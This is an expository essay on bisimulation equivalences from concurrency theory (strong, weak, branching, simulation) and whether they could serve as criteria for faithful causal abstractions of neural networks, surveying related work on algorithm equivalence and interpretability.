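A *bisimulation* pairs states of one system with states of another. Whenever one of two paired states can take a step, the other must be able to take a matching step, and the states they reach must again be a pair. When both systems are deterministic and a function α pairs their states, this gives the commuting diagram for a single step. Causal abstraction has a diagram of the same shape, with interventions in place of steps. The network takes steps by itself, whereas an experimenter intervenes on it from outside.

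Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym (2025), in *Causality and Decision-making*, combine the two ideas in a logic for distributed computer systems and their security. Each component in their systems has a rule for what it does next, and an intervention permanently replaces some of these rules. In one of their examples, a component cycles through three behaviours, and a second component changes only when the first is in its second behaviour. Freezing the first component in its first behaviour therefore prevents the second from ever changing.

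Two systems in given states are *bisimilar under intervention* if they meet three conditions:

- The same basic facts hold in both states.
- Either system can match any step of the other, and the resulting states are again bisimilar.
- For any intervention on either system, there is an intervention on the other that leaves the two bisimilar.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that bisimilar systems satisfy the same formulas of their logic, which can express what is possible after a step or an intervention. The converse holds for finite systems if the formulas leave out an operator that splits a system into parts.

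This is stricter than IIA because it compares the facts at every state. It is also looser because it accepts any intervention that restores the match, whereas causal abstraction fixes in advance which neurons correspond to which variable. Chakraborty and colleagues leave learning AI systems for future work. Their definition would have to allow silent steps before a short algorithm could match a network with many layers.

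## The case for branching bisimulation

Bisimulation compares the options two systems have at each moment of a run. Several versions allow silent steps, and they differ in what they require of the states a system passes through during those steps.

An example without silent steps shows why options matter. One drinks machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee. Another unpredictably selects one of the two drinks as it takes the coin. Both can perform "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", so they are trace equivalent, but only the first gives the customer a choice after the coin.

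Concurrency theorists write such systems as formulas, in which adjacent actions happen in sequence and a plus sign separates alternatives. If a is the coin, b is tea and c is coffee, the first machine is a(b + c) and the second is ab + ac.

Bisimulation in its basic form, also called *strong bisimulation*, tells these machines apart. In symbols, it is a symmetric matching between states that meets this condition:

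```
If s matches t, and s --a--> s',
then t --a--> t' for some t' that matches s'.
```

Two systems are strongly bisimilar if some such matching pairs their initial states. The drinks machines are not strongly bisimilar, because the second can take a coin and reach a state that offers only tea, while the first machine's only coin step leads to a state that offers both tea and coffee.

Strong bisimulation treats a silent step like any other action. A network with three hidden layers takes two silent steps between input and output, so it can't be strongly bisimilar to an algorithm that takes none, even if the two always give the same answer.

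### The clause that differs

Robin Milner, a founder of concurrency theory, proposed a looser condition, *weak bisimulation*, also called observation equivalence. It lets t take any number of silent steps before and after the visible one. In 1989, van Glabbeek and Weijland, in *Branching Time and Abstraction in Bisimulation Semantics*, introduced *branching bisimulation* by adding two requirements to Milner's. With a double arrow for any number of silent steps, including none, the conditions are:

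```
If s matches t, and s --a--> s', then

weak:        t ==> t1 --a--> t2 ==> t'   and s' matches t'
branching:   the same, and also s matches t1 and s' matches t2
```

If a is itself a silent step, t may also stay where it is, provided that s' matches t.

Weak bisimulation does not require t1 or t2 to match any state. Under branching bisimulation, t may still take silent steps first, but the state it reaches must still match s. The visible step must then lead directly to a state that matches s', so no further silent steps are needed.

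Strongly bisimilar systems are always branching bisimilar, and branching bisimilar systems are always weakly bisimilar. Van Glabbeek and Weijland give two examples of weakly bisimilar systems that aren't branching bisimilar.

### Two pairs of processes

The first pair is a(τb + c) and a(τb + c) + ab. As drinks machines, they look like this:

```
First machine:    start --coin--> U
                  U --coffee--> end
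                  U --τ--> V
                  V --tea--> end

Second machine:   the same arrows, plus
                  start --coin--> V
```

In state U, the machine offers coffee but may silently switch to V, where it offers only tea. The second machine can also go straight to V when it takes the coin.

Weak bisimulation accepts this pair because, when the second machine goes straight to V, the first can take the coin, pass through U, and silently move on to V. Branching bisimulation rejects the pair because the state that the first machine reaches directly after the coin must match V. That state is U, which offers coffee, while V doesn't. The second machine sometimes makes the choice between the drinks as it takes the coin, whereas the first always makes it afterwards.

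The second pair is τa + b and τa + a + b:

```
First process:    start --b--> end
                  start --τ--> X
                  X --a--> end

Second process:   the same arrows, plus
                  start --a--> end
```

The first process has to move silently to X before it can perform a, and b is no longer possible at X. The second process can perform a from its start state, where b is still possible. This difference doesn't matter for weak bisimulation. Branching bisimulation requires X to match the second process's start state, and they don't match because only the start state allows b.

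Each pair breaks one of the two added requirements. Computer scientists have also studied the equivalences that keep only one of them, called eta and delay bisimulation:

| Equivalence | State before the visible step must match | State after it must match | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | No | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Eta | Yes | No | Equivalent | Different |
| Delay | No | Yes | Different | Equivalent |
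| Branching | Yes | Yes | Different | Different |

### Inert steps and coloured traces

Branching bisimulation ignores a silent step only if it is *inert*, meaning that performing it loses no capabilities, as Middelburg explains. The silent step in aτb is inert because b is the only possible continuation both before and after it. The step from U to V is not inert because coffee is no longer available after it.

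Whether a step is inert can depend on its surroundings. The processes τb and b are branching bisimilar. But adding the alternative c to each gives τb + c and b + c, which are not even weakly bisimilar, because the silent step in the first now removes the option of doing c. Van Glabbeek and Weijland therefore also define a *rooted* version, in which an initial state may match only another initial state. If two processes are equivalent in this stricter sense, one can safely replace the other within a larger process. Anyone replacing a component of a network with a simpler one would need a guarantee of this kind.

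The definition of branching bisimulation checks only the states just before and after a step, but requiring every intermediate state to match as well would give the same equivalence. This follows from the *stuttering property*. If a system moves silently from r to r' through several other states, and both r and r' are branching bisimilar to s, then so are all the states in between. Roughly, this is because an intermediate state can, after some more silent steps, do whatever r' can, and r can do whatever the intermediate state can. A series of silent steps between equivalent states therefore can't lose an option and then regain it.

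Van Glabbeek and Weijland also describe branching bisimulation using colours instead of matchings. They give each state a colour that stands for its remaining options. A *coloured trace* lists the colours and actions along a path, leaving out silent steps that don't change the colour. A colouring is consistent if states of the same colour have the same coloured traces. Two systems are branching bisimilar exactly when some consistent colouring gives them the same coloured traces.

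If U and V also serve as the names of colours, the first pair of machines has these complete coloured traces:

```
Both machines:         start, coin, U, coffee, end
                       start, coin, U, τ, V, tea, end

Second machine only:   start, coin, V, tea, end
```

Without the colours and silent steps, the last two lines are both "coin, tea". With them, the second machine has a trace that the first lacks. (For the same reason, the two start states should strictly have different colours.)

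Merging all states of the same colour produces a smaller system. Van Glabbeek and Weijland prove that merging as many states as a consistent colouring allows gives a unique result, except for the names of the states. Two systems are equivalent in the rooted sense exactly when this merging gives the same result for both.

Branching bisimulation merges states, which is close to what interpretability researchers want from an abstraction map α. *Bisimulation maps in presheaf categories* (2019) proves that two states are branching bisimilar exactly when some suitable function sends both to the same state of another system. So although the definition allows one state to match many others, we can always express the equivalence with a function, as an abstraction map requires.

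### Claims about what happens along the way

The difference between weak and branching bisimulation affects which claims about a system carry over to systems equivalent to it. The two coin machines are weakly bisimilar, but they differ on the claim that after a customer starts using the machine, coffee will eventually become available. "Eventually" means that every path reaches a state where coffee is available. The claim is true of the first machine, which always passes through U, but false of the second, which can go from the coin to V and then serve tea.

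In the later journal version, *Branching Time and Abstraction*, van Glabbeek and Weijland generalize this. Suppose a logic distinguishes exactly the processes that weak bisimulation distinguishes. Since U and V are not weakly bisimilar, some formula in the logic, such as "coffee is available", is true of U and false of V. If the logic also has an "eventually" operator, it can distinguish the two machines, which contradicts the assumption because they are weakly bisimilar. So no logic with that operator can match weak bisimulation exactly.

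Claims about neural networks are often about a state that every run passes through. An example is the claim that, on every input to the equality task, the network computes whether the first pair matches before it produces its output. If we knew only that the network and a simple algorithm were weakly bisimilar, showing that this claim holds for the algorithm wouldn't show that it holds for the network.

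Branching bisimulation needs a repair to handle processes that can loop silently forever, as van Glabbeek, Luttik and Trčka point out in *Branching Bisimilarity with Explicit Divergence*. A process that can silently return to its initial state is branching bisimilar to the same process without that loop, but it might go round the loop forever and never reach the states that the other process must reach. Their version, *branching bisimilarity with explicit divergence*, also requires equivalent systems to match each other's endless silent activity. It preserves every claim in a standard logic that includes "eventually", except claims about the next step. A forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers, so it has no endless silent loops.

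### Going backwards

De Nicola, Montanari and Vaandrager, in *Back and Forth Bisimulations* (1990), arrived at branching bisimulation by another route. They required each system to match the other's steps backwards as well as forwards. A system may go back only along the path it took, so the matching is between whole histories rather than single states.

If every action is visible, allowing backward moves still gives strong bisimulation. When there are silent steps, De Nicola and colleagues prove that adding backward moves to weak bisimulation gives exactly branching bisimulation.

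The second pair of processes, τa + a + b and τa + b, differ in what is possible after a is undone. In τa + a + b, one can perform a directly from the start, and undoing it then always leads back to the start, where b is possible. In τa + b, the only way to perform a is through X, so undoing a can lead back to X, where b is not possible. De Nicola and colleagues express the difference as a formula that is true only of τa + a + b: one can perform a in such a way that, however one then goes back over it, b is possible.

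They also added backward moves to eta, delay and branching bisimulation, and got branching bisimulation each time. They take this as evidence that it is a natural notion rather than an arbitrary point on a scale of strictness. The result also gives the extra clauses a practical meaning, because an observer who can rewind a run can detect the differences that weak bisimulation does not capture.

### Many layers as one step

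Branching bisimulation is attractive for interpretability mainly because it lets many small steps count as one. In *Research agenda*, Jenner calls this *temporal abstraction* and says the proposed format lacks it. One example is a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can simulate any other. The simulated machine seems a natural abstraction of the whole computation, but the simulator takes several steps for each step of the machine it simulates. Jenner also lists bisimulation as related work, and thinks its one-sided version, where one system simulates another but not necessarily the reverse, may be a good candidate for abstractions of transition systems.

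Imagine a network with six hidden layers that solves the equality task by storing the four objects in its first three layers, the two truth values in the next two, and the answer in the last:

```
Network      h1 -τ-> h2 -τ-> h3 -τ-> h4 -τ-> h5 -τ-> h6
α            objects objects objects truths  truths  answer
```

The single-step commuting diagram fails at the first step, because the algorithm moves from the objects to the truth values while h2 still holds the objects. In a branching bisimulation, the algorithm may stay in its current state while the network moves from h1 to h3, as long as h1, h2 and h3 all match that state.

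Allowing this waiting makes the test very lenient if only the final answer is visible. All the silent steps are then inert, so even the algorithm's own three states could merge into one. The test can keep the intermediate stages distinct only if they differ in their options or in something else we choose to make visible, and whether a network's states differ in this way is disputed.

A reader similarly proposed, in the comments on Jenner's post, counting several steps of the full computation as one if they led to a state that α maps to the abstraction's next state. Jenner replied that α would then have to map every intermediate state to the abstraction's state before the step, which might not be possible for some computations. The stuttering property in effect describes this requirement on the intermediate states.

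Jenner preferred to apply α only at moments the abstraction specifies. This would be more flexible, because it could skip a layer that has overwritten the first pair of objects with a truth value but hasn't yet compared the second pair. Such a layer holds neither the four objects nor both truth values. But skipping states gives up the check on what happens between the chosen moments, which is what branching bisimulation adds to weak bisimulation.

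Branching bisimulation is one way to make Ayonrinde and Jaburi's layer-by-layer standard of faithfulness precise without requiring the abstraction to have a separate stage for every layer, though they don't propose bisimulation themselves.

### Splitting a step in two

Researchers may change what they count as one step as they look more closely at a network. They might first treat a transformer layer as a single step, and later separate its attention from the multi-layer perceptron that follows.

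Van Glabbeek and Weijland show that if two processes without parallel parts are branching bisimilar, they remain so after we replace an action in both with the same series of smaller actions. They also show that weak bisimulation lacks this property.

The coin machines illustrate the problem with weak bisimulation. Suppose that taking a coin consists of two visible steps, inserting it and pressing a button. After the insertion, the second machine may already be on the path that leads only to tea. The first machine is in a state from which pressing the button makes coffee available, and it can't silently move to the tea-only state because the customer hasn't pressed the button yet. The machines were weakly bisimilar when taking a coin was one step, but they no longer are when it is two. They are not branching bisimilar in either case.

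In many applications, however, the two equivalences give the same result. Van Glabbeek and Weijland prove that weak and branching bisimulation agree whenever one of the two systems has no silent steps. Engineers who verify a communication protocol usually compare a complicated implementation with a specification in which every step is visible, and van Glabbeek and Weijland knew of no verifications that did otherwise. The two equivalences would also agree when comparing a network with an algorithm that has only visible steps. Branching bisimulation is stricter only if the algorithm also has silent steps, like the three-stage one above.

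### When nobody has settled what is observable

In the conclusion of *Branching Time and Abstraction*, van Glabbeek and Weijland recommend branching bisimulation for verifying concurrent systems when it is still unclear what counts as observable. They think the best equivalence is usually the one that distinguishes exactly the systems an observer can tell apart, provided it is clear what is observable. Otherwise, a proof based on such an equivalence may fail as soon as someone finds a way to observe a little more. They say a proof that preserves the internal structure doesn't depend on a correct estimate of what observers can see.

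Interpretability is in this position. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Sun and Toneva, names the lack of a precise notion of a valid interpretation as one of the field's key challenges. What researchers can detect also changes with their methods. In the equality network, a search through groups of neurons largely missed the two truth values that rotations later revealed.

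But this argument supports only findings that two systems are equivalent, because a finding that they differ may concern a detail that no one will ever need. It also holds only if observers can't see more than the internal structure that branching bisimulation preserves. Van Glabbeek and Weijland warn that in more complex systems, internal structure may include which events cause which. This may apply to neural networks, because they compute many things in parallel.

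The most serious difficulty is that the guarantee depends on which steps are treated as silent. If two systems are branching bisimilar, new ways of testing their options won't distinguish them, but an observer who can see a supposedly silent step might. Researchers can already read every activation in a network, so calling the layers silent is a choice to ignore what they contain. Anyone who later cares about the contents will have to compare the systems again.

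Van Glabbeek and Weijland argue that a looser equivalence couldn't offer the same protection, because one can describe tests that detect everything branching bisimulation distinguishes. They concede that these tests may not be very realistic, but say the same of the tests Milner used to justify weak bisimulation. Critics of bisimulation have long focused on whether such tests are realistic.

### Distinctions that ordinary observers can't test

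Bloom, Istrail and Meyer (2003), in *Bisimulation Can't Be Traced*, object that bisimulation distinguishes programs that no reasonable experiment could tell apart. They leave out silent steps for simplicity, though their preliminary investigations suggested that the conclusions generally apply with them too. Their example is a pair of processes:

```
First process:    a(bc + bd)
Second process:   a(bc + bd) + abc
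```

In the first process, after a, b leads unpredictably to a state that allows c or to one that allows d. The second process can do the same, but it can also take a different a step, after which b always leads to c. The processes are not bisimilar, because the first has no state in which b is possible and always leads to c.

An observer who watches complete runs sees only "a, b, c" and "a, b, d" from either process. Bloom and colleagues define a broad class of programming languages with well-structured rules and prove that a larger program written in any of them has the same traces whichever of the two processes it contains.

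Suppose the observer can also copy the process after a and run each copy separately. If one copy leads to c and another to d, the observer knows that both were possible. But if every copy leads to c, the process may be in the special state, or it may have taken the same branch each time. Bloom and colleagues show that adding copying and a way to control communication between the copies to one standard language gives a looser equivalence called *ready simulation*. This equivalence still treats the two processes as the same.

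To tell them apart, an observer must also be able to examine every possible outcome of an unpredictable step. This is called *global testing*. Milner pictured it as control over the weather, assuming that the weather determines which branch a process takes. Van Glabbeek and Weijland acknowledge that the main criticism of bisimulation is that it requires such extraordinary observers.

### Researchers can copy and restart a network

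With a neural network, a researcher can stop a forward pass at any layer, save the hidden state, make as many copies as needed, and restart the network from each one. Interchange interventions already use saved activations, which also let the researcher return to an earlier layer, as the backward moves of De Nicola and colleagues require.

Global testing is also much easier for a neural network than for a concurrent program. With its inputs and settings fixed, each layer has only one possible result, so one run covers every possibility. A language model's next word may be random, but the researcher can read the probability of each word and continue from any of them. If bc and bd were two such continuations, the researcher could run both without waiting for them to occur by chance.

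This reply is an inference from how researchers experiment on networks, and nobody appears to have published it. Geiger and colleagues offer the nearest published support. They also judge a network by how it responds to interventions, but they don't discuss bisimulation's observability problem.

The reply answers the charge that the distinctions are untestable, but as an argument for branching bisimulation it proves too much. A researcher who can read every activation can distinguish any two hidden states that differ even in the last decimal place. If every observable difference mattered, no simpler algorithm would be faithful to any network. Supporters of branching bisimulation therefore need to explain why an abstraction should preserve a state's options but may discard the rest. They could answer that the options determine what the system can still do, which is what people want to predict.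 That answer works only if networks have such options, which is doubtful because each step of a forward pass has only one possible result.

### How little has been tried

No published work appears to apply branching bisimulation to a trained neural network. The closest studies use other kinds of bisimulation or apply branching bisimulation to other kinds of systems.

To make neural networks easier to verify, *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) defines a bisimulation that merges neurons and produces a smaller network with exactly the same input-output behaviour. Requiring exact agreement limits how much a network can shrink, so the paper also defines an approximate version with a bound on how far the outputs may differ from the original's. The merging takes place within a layer, so it doesn't combine several layers into one step.

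*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) compares networks with different numbers of layers. It merges a large network and its compressed version into one network and calculates how far apart their outputs can be. Despite its name, this approximate bisimulation relation is therefore closer to input-output agreement with a margin of error than to a test of intermediate states. In *Dynamic network functional comparison via approximate-bisimulation* (2015), Donnarumma, Murano and Prevete proposed approximate bisimulation for comparing the behaviour of dynamic networks, whose states change over time.

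*ATLAS* (2026), which presents a system for automated science, comes closer to comparing internal states. It designs experiments and uses the results to find models of an unknown system, such as one that learns by trial and error. To score a model, the researchers train neural networks to translate between its internal states and the true system's, in both directions. On one learning task, models built from 100 experiments that *ATLAS* designed scored as well as models built from 500 random ones. These scores compare one explicit model with another, and the neural networks only translate between their states.

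*Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds branching bisimulations automatically. It learns a small, finite version of a system whose steps can have several outcomes. This version ignores inert steps, and researchers can use it to check claims about what the system can or must do. The paper applies the algorithm to transition systems of the kind that engineers verify, not to trained networks.

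Interpretability has instead borrowed from a neighbouring part of computer science, *abstract interpretation*, which approximates what a program does without running it on every input. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) uses it as inspiration for axioms that an interpretation should satisfy, including that it approximately describes the network part by part. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues tested these axioms on a transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, a standard problem in logic. Their work shows that a formal criterion from the study of programs can work on a real, if small, network.

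Nobody has tried the same with branching bisimulation, although fast algorithms for it exist. Groote and Jansen present one in *A State-Based O(m log n) Partitioning Algorithm for Branching Bisimilarity*, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of arrows in the system. A large language model has too many states to list, but a network with three hidden layers that adds numbers on a 59-hour clock has at most 10,443 hidden states, three for each input, which is small by the standards of this field. Deciding what to make visible is harder, because if only the sums were visible, the result would be no more informative than a lookup table.

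## The case that no single equivalence is right

Each of the first three answers is a single test for all abstractions. The fourth is that the right test depends on what the abstraction will be used for. Computer scientists have had a similar argument about when two programs express the same algorithm.

The logician Richard Shore asked for a formal definition of "algorithm" that would settle when two programs express the same algorithm, rather than just compute the same function. He called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, agree, and argue that no precise equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". They consider only programs that run one step at a time, with no randomness and no outside interaction. A relation that worked for all programs would have to work for these too, so their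 argument extends to programs in general.

### Three versions of Euclid's algorithm

Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. Textbooks usually divide one number by the other and continue with the remainder. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. A third version replaces the remainder with the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller. For 30 and 8, that distance is 2, because the nearest multiple of 8 is 32.

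```
Division:          (30, 8) -> (8, 6) -> (6, 2) -> 2
Subtraction:       (30, 8) -> (22, 8) -> (14, 8) -> (6, 8)
                           -> (6, 2) -> (4, 2) -> (2, 2) -> 2
Nearest multiple:  (30, 8) -> (8, 2) -> 2
```

Blass and colleagues think one can reasonably argue that the first two versions of the Euclidean algorithm, which use subtraction and division, are different algorithms, because the subtraction version is slower and a child who can't yet divide can carry it out. Yet people call all three versions the Euclidean algorithm.

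Blass and colleagues never mention bisimulation. The closest relation they discuss is *behavioural equivalence*, which requires two programs to have the same states, the same initial states and the same step function. This is stricter than strong bisimulation, which lets the two systems have different states. Blass and colleagues consider behavioural equivalence too strict because people don't expect two versions of an algorithm to match step by step or to use the same variable names.

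That objection doesn't apply to branching bisimulation, which allows extra silent steps. Suppose an observer sees each new remainder and the final answer, and the larger number always comes first. Then the division and subtraction versions are branching bisimilar, since both show 6, then 2, then the answer, and the other subtractions are silent. The nearest-multiple version never shows the 6, so it counts as different. Hiding the remainders would make all three equivalent, but it would leave only the answers to compare, so every correct method of finding the largest common divisor would count as Euclid's algorithm.

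### Purposes and small changes

Another of their examples combines two programs. The first turns an input into a long text, and the second reads that text and produces an answer. We can store the whole text, or store none of it and rerun the first program whenever the second needs another character. If each program is fast and needs little memory, storing the text is fast but may need a lot of memory. Rerunning the first program needs little memory, but the total running time can grow with the square of the input's length.

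Two programs that differ in how much time or memory they use are different algorithms to someone with a tight limit on either, but someone with plenty of both can treat the difference as an implementation detail. Blass and colleagues conclude that any worthwhile notion of sameness will suit some more or less specific purpose.

The problem remains even for one person with one purpose, because small differences can add up. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one item, separating the smaller items from the larger ones, and sorting each part the same way. Programmers often stop splitting when a part has at most M items and finish with insertion sort, which puts items into place one at a time. Changing M from 10 to 11 hardly seems to make a new algorithm, and neither does any later increase by one. But if the list has 1,000 items and M is 1,000, the program never splits the list and is just insertion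 sort.

An equivalence relation has to be transitive, so if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Quicksort can be written to switch to insertion sort on lists of M or fewer items, and raising M brings it closer to insertion sort. An equivalence relation must therefore either treat quicksort and insertion sort as one algorithm or separate the versions for some M and M + 1, though nobody sees an important difference between them.

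This is a strong argument against capturing the everyday notion, but a weaker one against using precise relations. Branching bisimulation can be useful even if it distinguishes some processes that we would intuitively call the same. The argument is a bigger problem for someone who says a network "uses" a certain algorithm without saying which differences count, as may have happened in the dispute over Clock and Pizza.

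Other researchers have tried to define algorithms as classes of equivalent programs anyway. Yanofsky (2006), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, lists changes that most people would agree leave a program essentially the same, and accepts that others may prefer a different list. Middelburg (2024), in *On the Formalization of the Notion of an Algorithm*, defines one relation that is too strict, one that is too loose, and a third in between that is "likely" appropriate. Neither offers the conclusive argument that Shore wanted. Gurevich and Huggins (1998) had already said, in *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that the correct equivalence depends on the beholder. They were responding to a proof that two decompositions of an algorithm are equivalent.

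### A map of equivalences

If the right relation depends on which differences matter, a list of candidates is useful. Van Glabbeek compiled one, the *linear-time–branching-time spectrum*. The part on silent steps contains 155 notions of what an observer can detect. *One Energy Game for the Spectrum between Branching Bisimilarity and Weak Trace Semantics* (Bisping and Jansen, 2024) organises much of that part, from weak traces, which record only visible actions, to a form of branching bisimulation.

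In Bisping and Jansen's account, each equivalence has its own language of formulas. Two systems are equivalent if no formula in that language is true of one and false of the other, so a richer language gives a stricter equivalence. They describe a language's richness with eight numbers, which limit, for example, how many actions a formula can mention in a row and how deeply it can nest the word "not".

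One of their examples works like this if we simplify it and turn it into drinks machines:

```
Fixed machine:       start --coin--> T        T --tea--> end
                     start --coin--> C        C --coffee--> end

Switching machine:   the same arrows, plus
                     T --τ--> C               C --τ--> T
```

Both machines can perform "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", so they have the same weak traces. But only the fixed machine can reach a state after the coin where coffee is no longer possible. Weak traces don't capture this difference because they only record what a machine can do. *Failures equivalence*, which also considers what a system can't do after a given trace, distinguishes the machines. So do weak and branching bisimulation, which are stricter.

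Bisping and Jansen use a game to find out which equivalences hold for a pair of systems. An attacker tries to show that the systems differ, and each move uses up part of a budget that has one entry for each of the eight numbers. An equivalence holds if the attacker cannot win with the budget that corresponds to it. Bisping and Jansen's prototype tool checks the whole range of equivalences at once.

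A user can also give the tool examples of systems that ought to count as the same or as different, and it finds which equivalences agree. Weak traces are enough for someone who cares only about which drinks come out, but someone who wants to know whether the machine can rule out coffee in advance needs at least failures equivalence. The calculation can take exponential time, so it suits only small systems, whereas there are fast algorithms for testing branching bisimulation alone.

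### Relations that run one way

Every relation so far has been symmetric, but abstraction isn't. A short algorithm leaves out details of the network it abstracts, but not the reverse. Blass and colleagues notice a similar asymmetry in how people talk. Someone who finally understands a complicated program might say that it is "just the same as" a simple one, but nobody would say the reverse. Blass and colleagues still think the everyday notion of sameness is symmetric, because the speaker would admit, if pressed, that the complicated program only implements the simple one.

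For abstractions, though, implementation may be the relation we want. In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) uses two presentations of Euclid's algorithm to argue that implementation is a *preorder*, a relation that is transitive but needn't hold in both directions. For instance, repeated subtraction is one way to carry out division, but not vice versa.

The standard one-way relation in concurrency theory is *simulation*. One system simulates another if it can match every step the other takes, and can keep doing so from the states they reach. The switching machine simulates the fixed one, but the fixed machine can't simulate the switching one, because none of the fixed machine's states after the coin allows both drinks. A detailed system *refines* a simpler description if it does only what the description allows. *Forward and Backward Simulations* explains that one of the two systems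 typically contains more details than the other, or is an optimised or distributed version of it.

In *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, Milner also started from a one-way relation and obtained an equivalence by requiring simulation in both directions. He described the resulting classes of programs only as "approximations to the algorithms" they express.

A one-way relation permits abstractions that the commuting diagram rules out. Take the layer from the first section, which turns (a, b) into (2b, 2a), and suppose that a and b are whole numbers. An abstraction that keeps only the first number failed because 3 had to lead to both 2 and 10:

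```
Layer:         (3, 1) -> (2, 6)        (3, 5) -> (10, 6)
Abstraction:   3 -> any even number
```

The problem disappears if the abstraction may have several arrows leaving one state. We let every number, including 3, lead to any even number. The abstraction then simulates the layer, but it no longer determines which even number comes next.

Only some conclusions carry over from such an abstraction to the network. Since every step in the abstraction leads to an even number, the layer's first output is always even. But the abstraction can go from 3 to 4, and we can't conclude that the network can do so from (3, 1). Simulation in this direction therefore supports claims about what the network will never do, but not about what it can do. That may be enough for checking that the network is safe.

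Simulation also has a trivial case. An abstraction with an arrow from every state to every state, including itself, simulates any network and rules nothing out. A one-way test therefore needs some precision requirement, just as the commuting diagram needs a condition that excludes the black box.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without first specifying it. If the networks share an interpretation, researchers could study a small network and apply what they learn to a large one.

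In Sun and Toneva's definition, a network *implements* an interpretation if the interpretation is a faithful abstraction of the network under one of the permitted mappings. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Because exact equality is too strict in practice, Sun and Toneva measure how far apart the two sets of implementations are. Their measure is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest member of the other set.

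Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, *Congruity*, works with samples:

1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The variant should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Check whether the first network's hidden states are at least as similar to its own variant's as to the second network's. Similarity here means how well a linear map can convert one set of hidden states into the other.
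3. Do the same for the second network, and repeat the whole procedure n times.
4. Count the "yes" answers, s, and calculate the score:

```
congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|
```

Each round has two questions. If the two networks are as similar to each other as to their own variants, about half the answers are "yes", so s is close to n and the score is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0.

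Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count its entries. They built a transformer for each algorithm and made 100 variants of each, all with at least 96% accuracy. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. So the score reflects degrees of similarity, and someone who regards all sorting methods as one algorithm could set a lower threshold than someone who doesn't.

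They then compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that models within each family use the same circuit for this task, and that the two families use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that interpreting the Pythia model with 160 million parameters is enough to interpret the one with 2.8 billion on this task.

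This evidence is weaker than that from the first experiment, because models in one family also share much of their design and training, which could itself make their hidden states similar. A better test would compare two models from the same family with different circuits, or two from different families with the same circuit. Sun and Toneva also can't fully explain why two of the smaller Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 models than expected.

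A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2: predicting the next word fragment and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity averaged 0.48 over all fragments. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and quotation marks and for sentence-ending punctuation, all of which depend heavily on grammar. It was about average for articles and prepositions.

Researchers who use the method still have to choose a level of detail. Sun and Toneva say that this level depends entirely on which changes researchers allow when they make the variants. For this reason they write "interpretation" instead of "algorithm", and they argue that a notion of equivalence with no fixed level of abstraction leads to absurd results. If an interpretation describes only the outputs and any mapping is allowed, every network that gives those outputs implements it. If the interpretation is the whole circuit and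 only one mapping is allowed, only that exact circuit implements it.

They also prove bounds that connect similar hidden states to similar interpretations. The upper bound includes a term for how much an interpretation's implementations differ from one another. This term is large for a very abstract interpretation, so the bound guarantees little even when hidden states are nearly identical.

### Why some choices are better than others

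Once someone has said what they want to predict, there are objective reasons to choose one test over another. For example, an engineer who plans to overwrite hidden states would be wrong to rely on a description that has only passed an output test.

Some tests also support more predictions than others. In Bisping and Jansen's framework, when one equivalence has a richer language than another, it is stricter and preserves every claim that the looser one preserves. Branching bisimulation is stricter than weak bisimulation, which is stricter than weak trace equivalence. The ranking is only partial because eta and delay bisimulation, for example, each detect a difference that the other misses.

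Each added requirement excludes some simple descriptions, so a stricter relation is not always better. A sensible rule is to use the loosest relation that preserves every claim one intends to rely on.

Choosing an equivalence to suit a purpose is hard when people don't yet know how they will use an abstraction. Van Glabbeek and Weijland would then choose the stricter equivalence to be safe. Someone who thinks no single equivalence is right can agree, since keeping one's options open is also a purpose. But they would add that a description that passes only a loose test may still be right for somebody with narrower needs.

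## Does a network's computation have branching points?

Branching bisimulation can be stricter than a comparison of outputs only if the systems have states with several possible continuations and can take steps that rule some of them out. A forward pass doesn't seem to have such states. For a given input and weights, each hidden state leads to exactly one next hidden state, and the last one leads to exactly one output.

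### A network and its lookup table

To see what follows from this, compare a network with the least informative description that still gets every answer right. This is a lookup table, which lists every input next to the network's answer. If only inputs and answers are visible, the two systems look like this:

```
Network:   start --in(x)--> h1(x) --τ--> h2(x) --τ--> h3(x) --out(y)--> end

Table:     START --in(x)--> row(x) --out(y)--> END
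```

There is one such path for each input x, and y is the network's answer to x. To prove that the two systems are branching bisimilar, we need a matching between their states that meets the definition. This one does:

```
start                     matches   START
h1(x), h2(x) and h3(x)    match     row(x), for every input x
end                       matches   END
```

We have to check that each system can match every step the other takes:

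- Both systems can read any input x. This takes them to h1(x) and row(x), which match.
- When the network moves silently from h1(x) to h2(x), or from h2(x) to h3(x), the table stays at row(x). The network's new state also matches row(x).
- When the network gives its answer at h3(x), the table gives the same answer at row(x), and both reach their final states.
- When the table gives its answer at row(x), the network may still be at h1(x) or h2(x). It then moves silently to h3(x), which still matches row(x), and gives the same answer.

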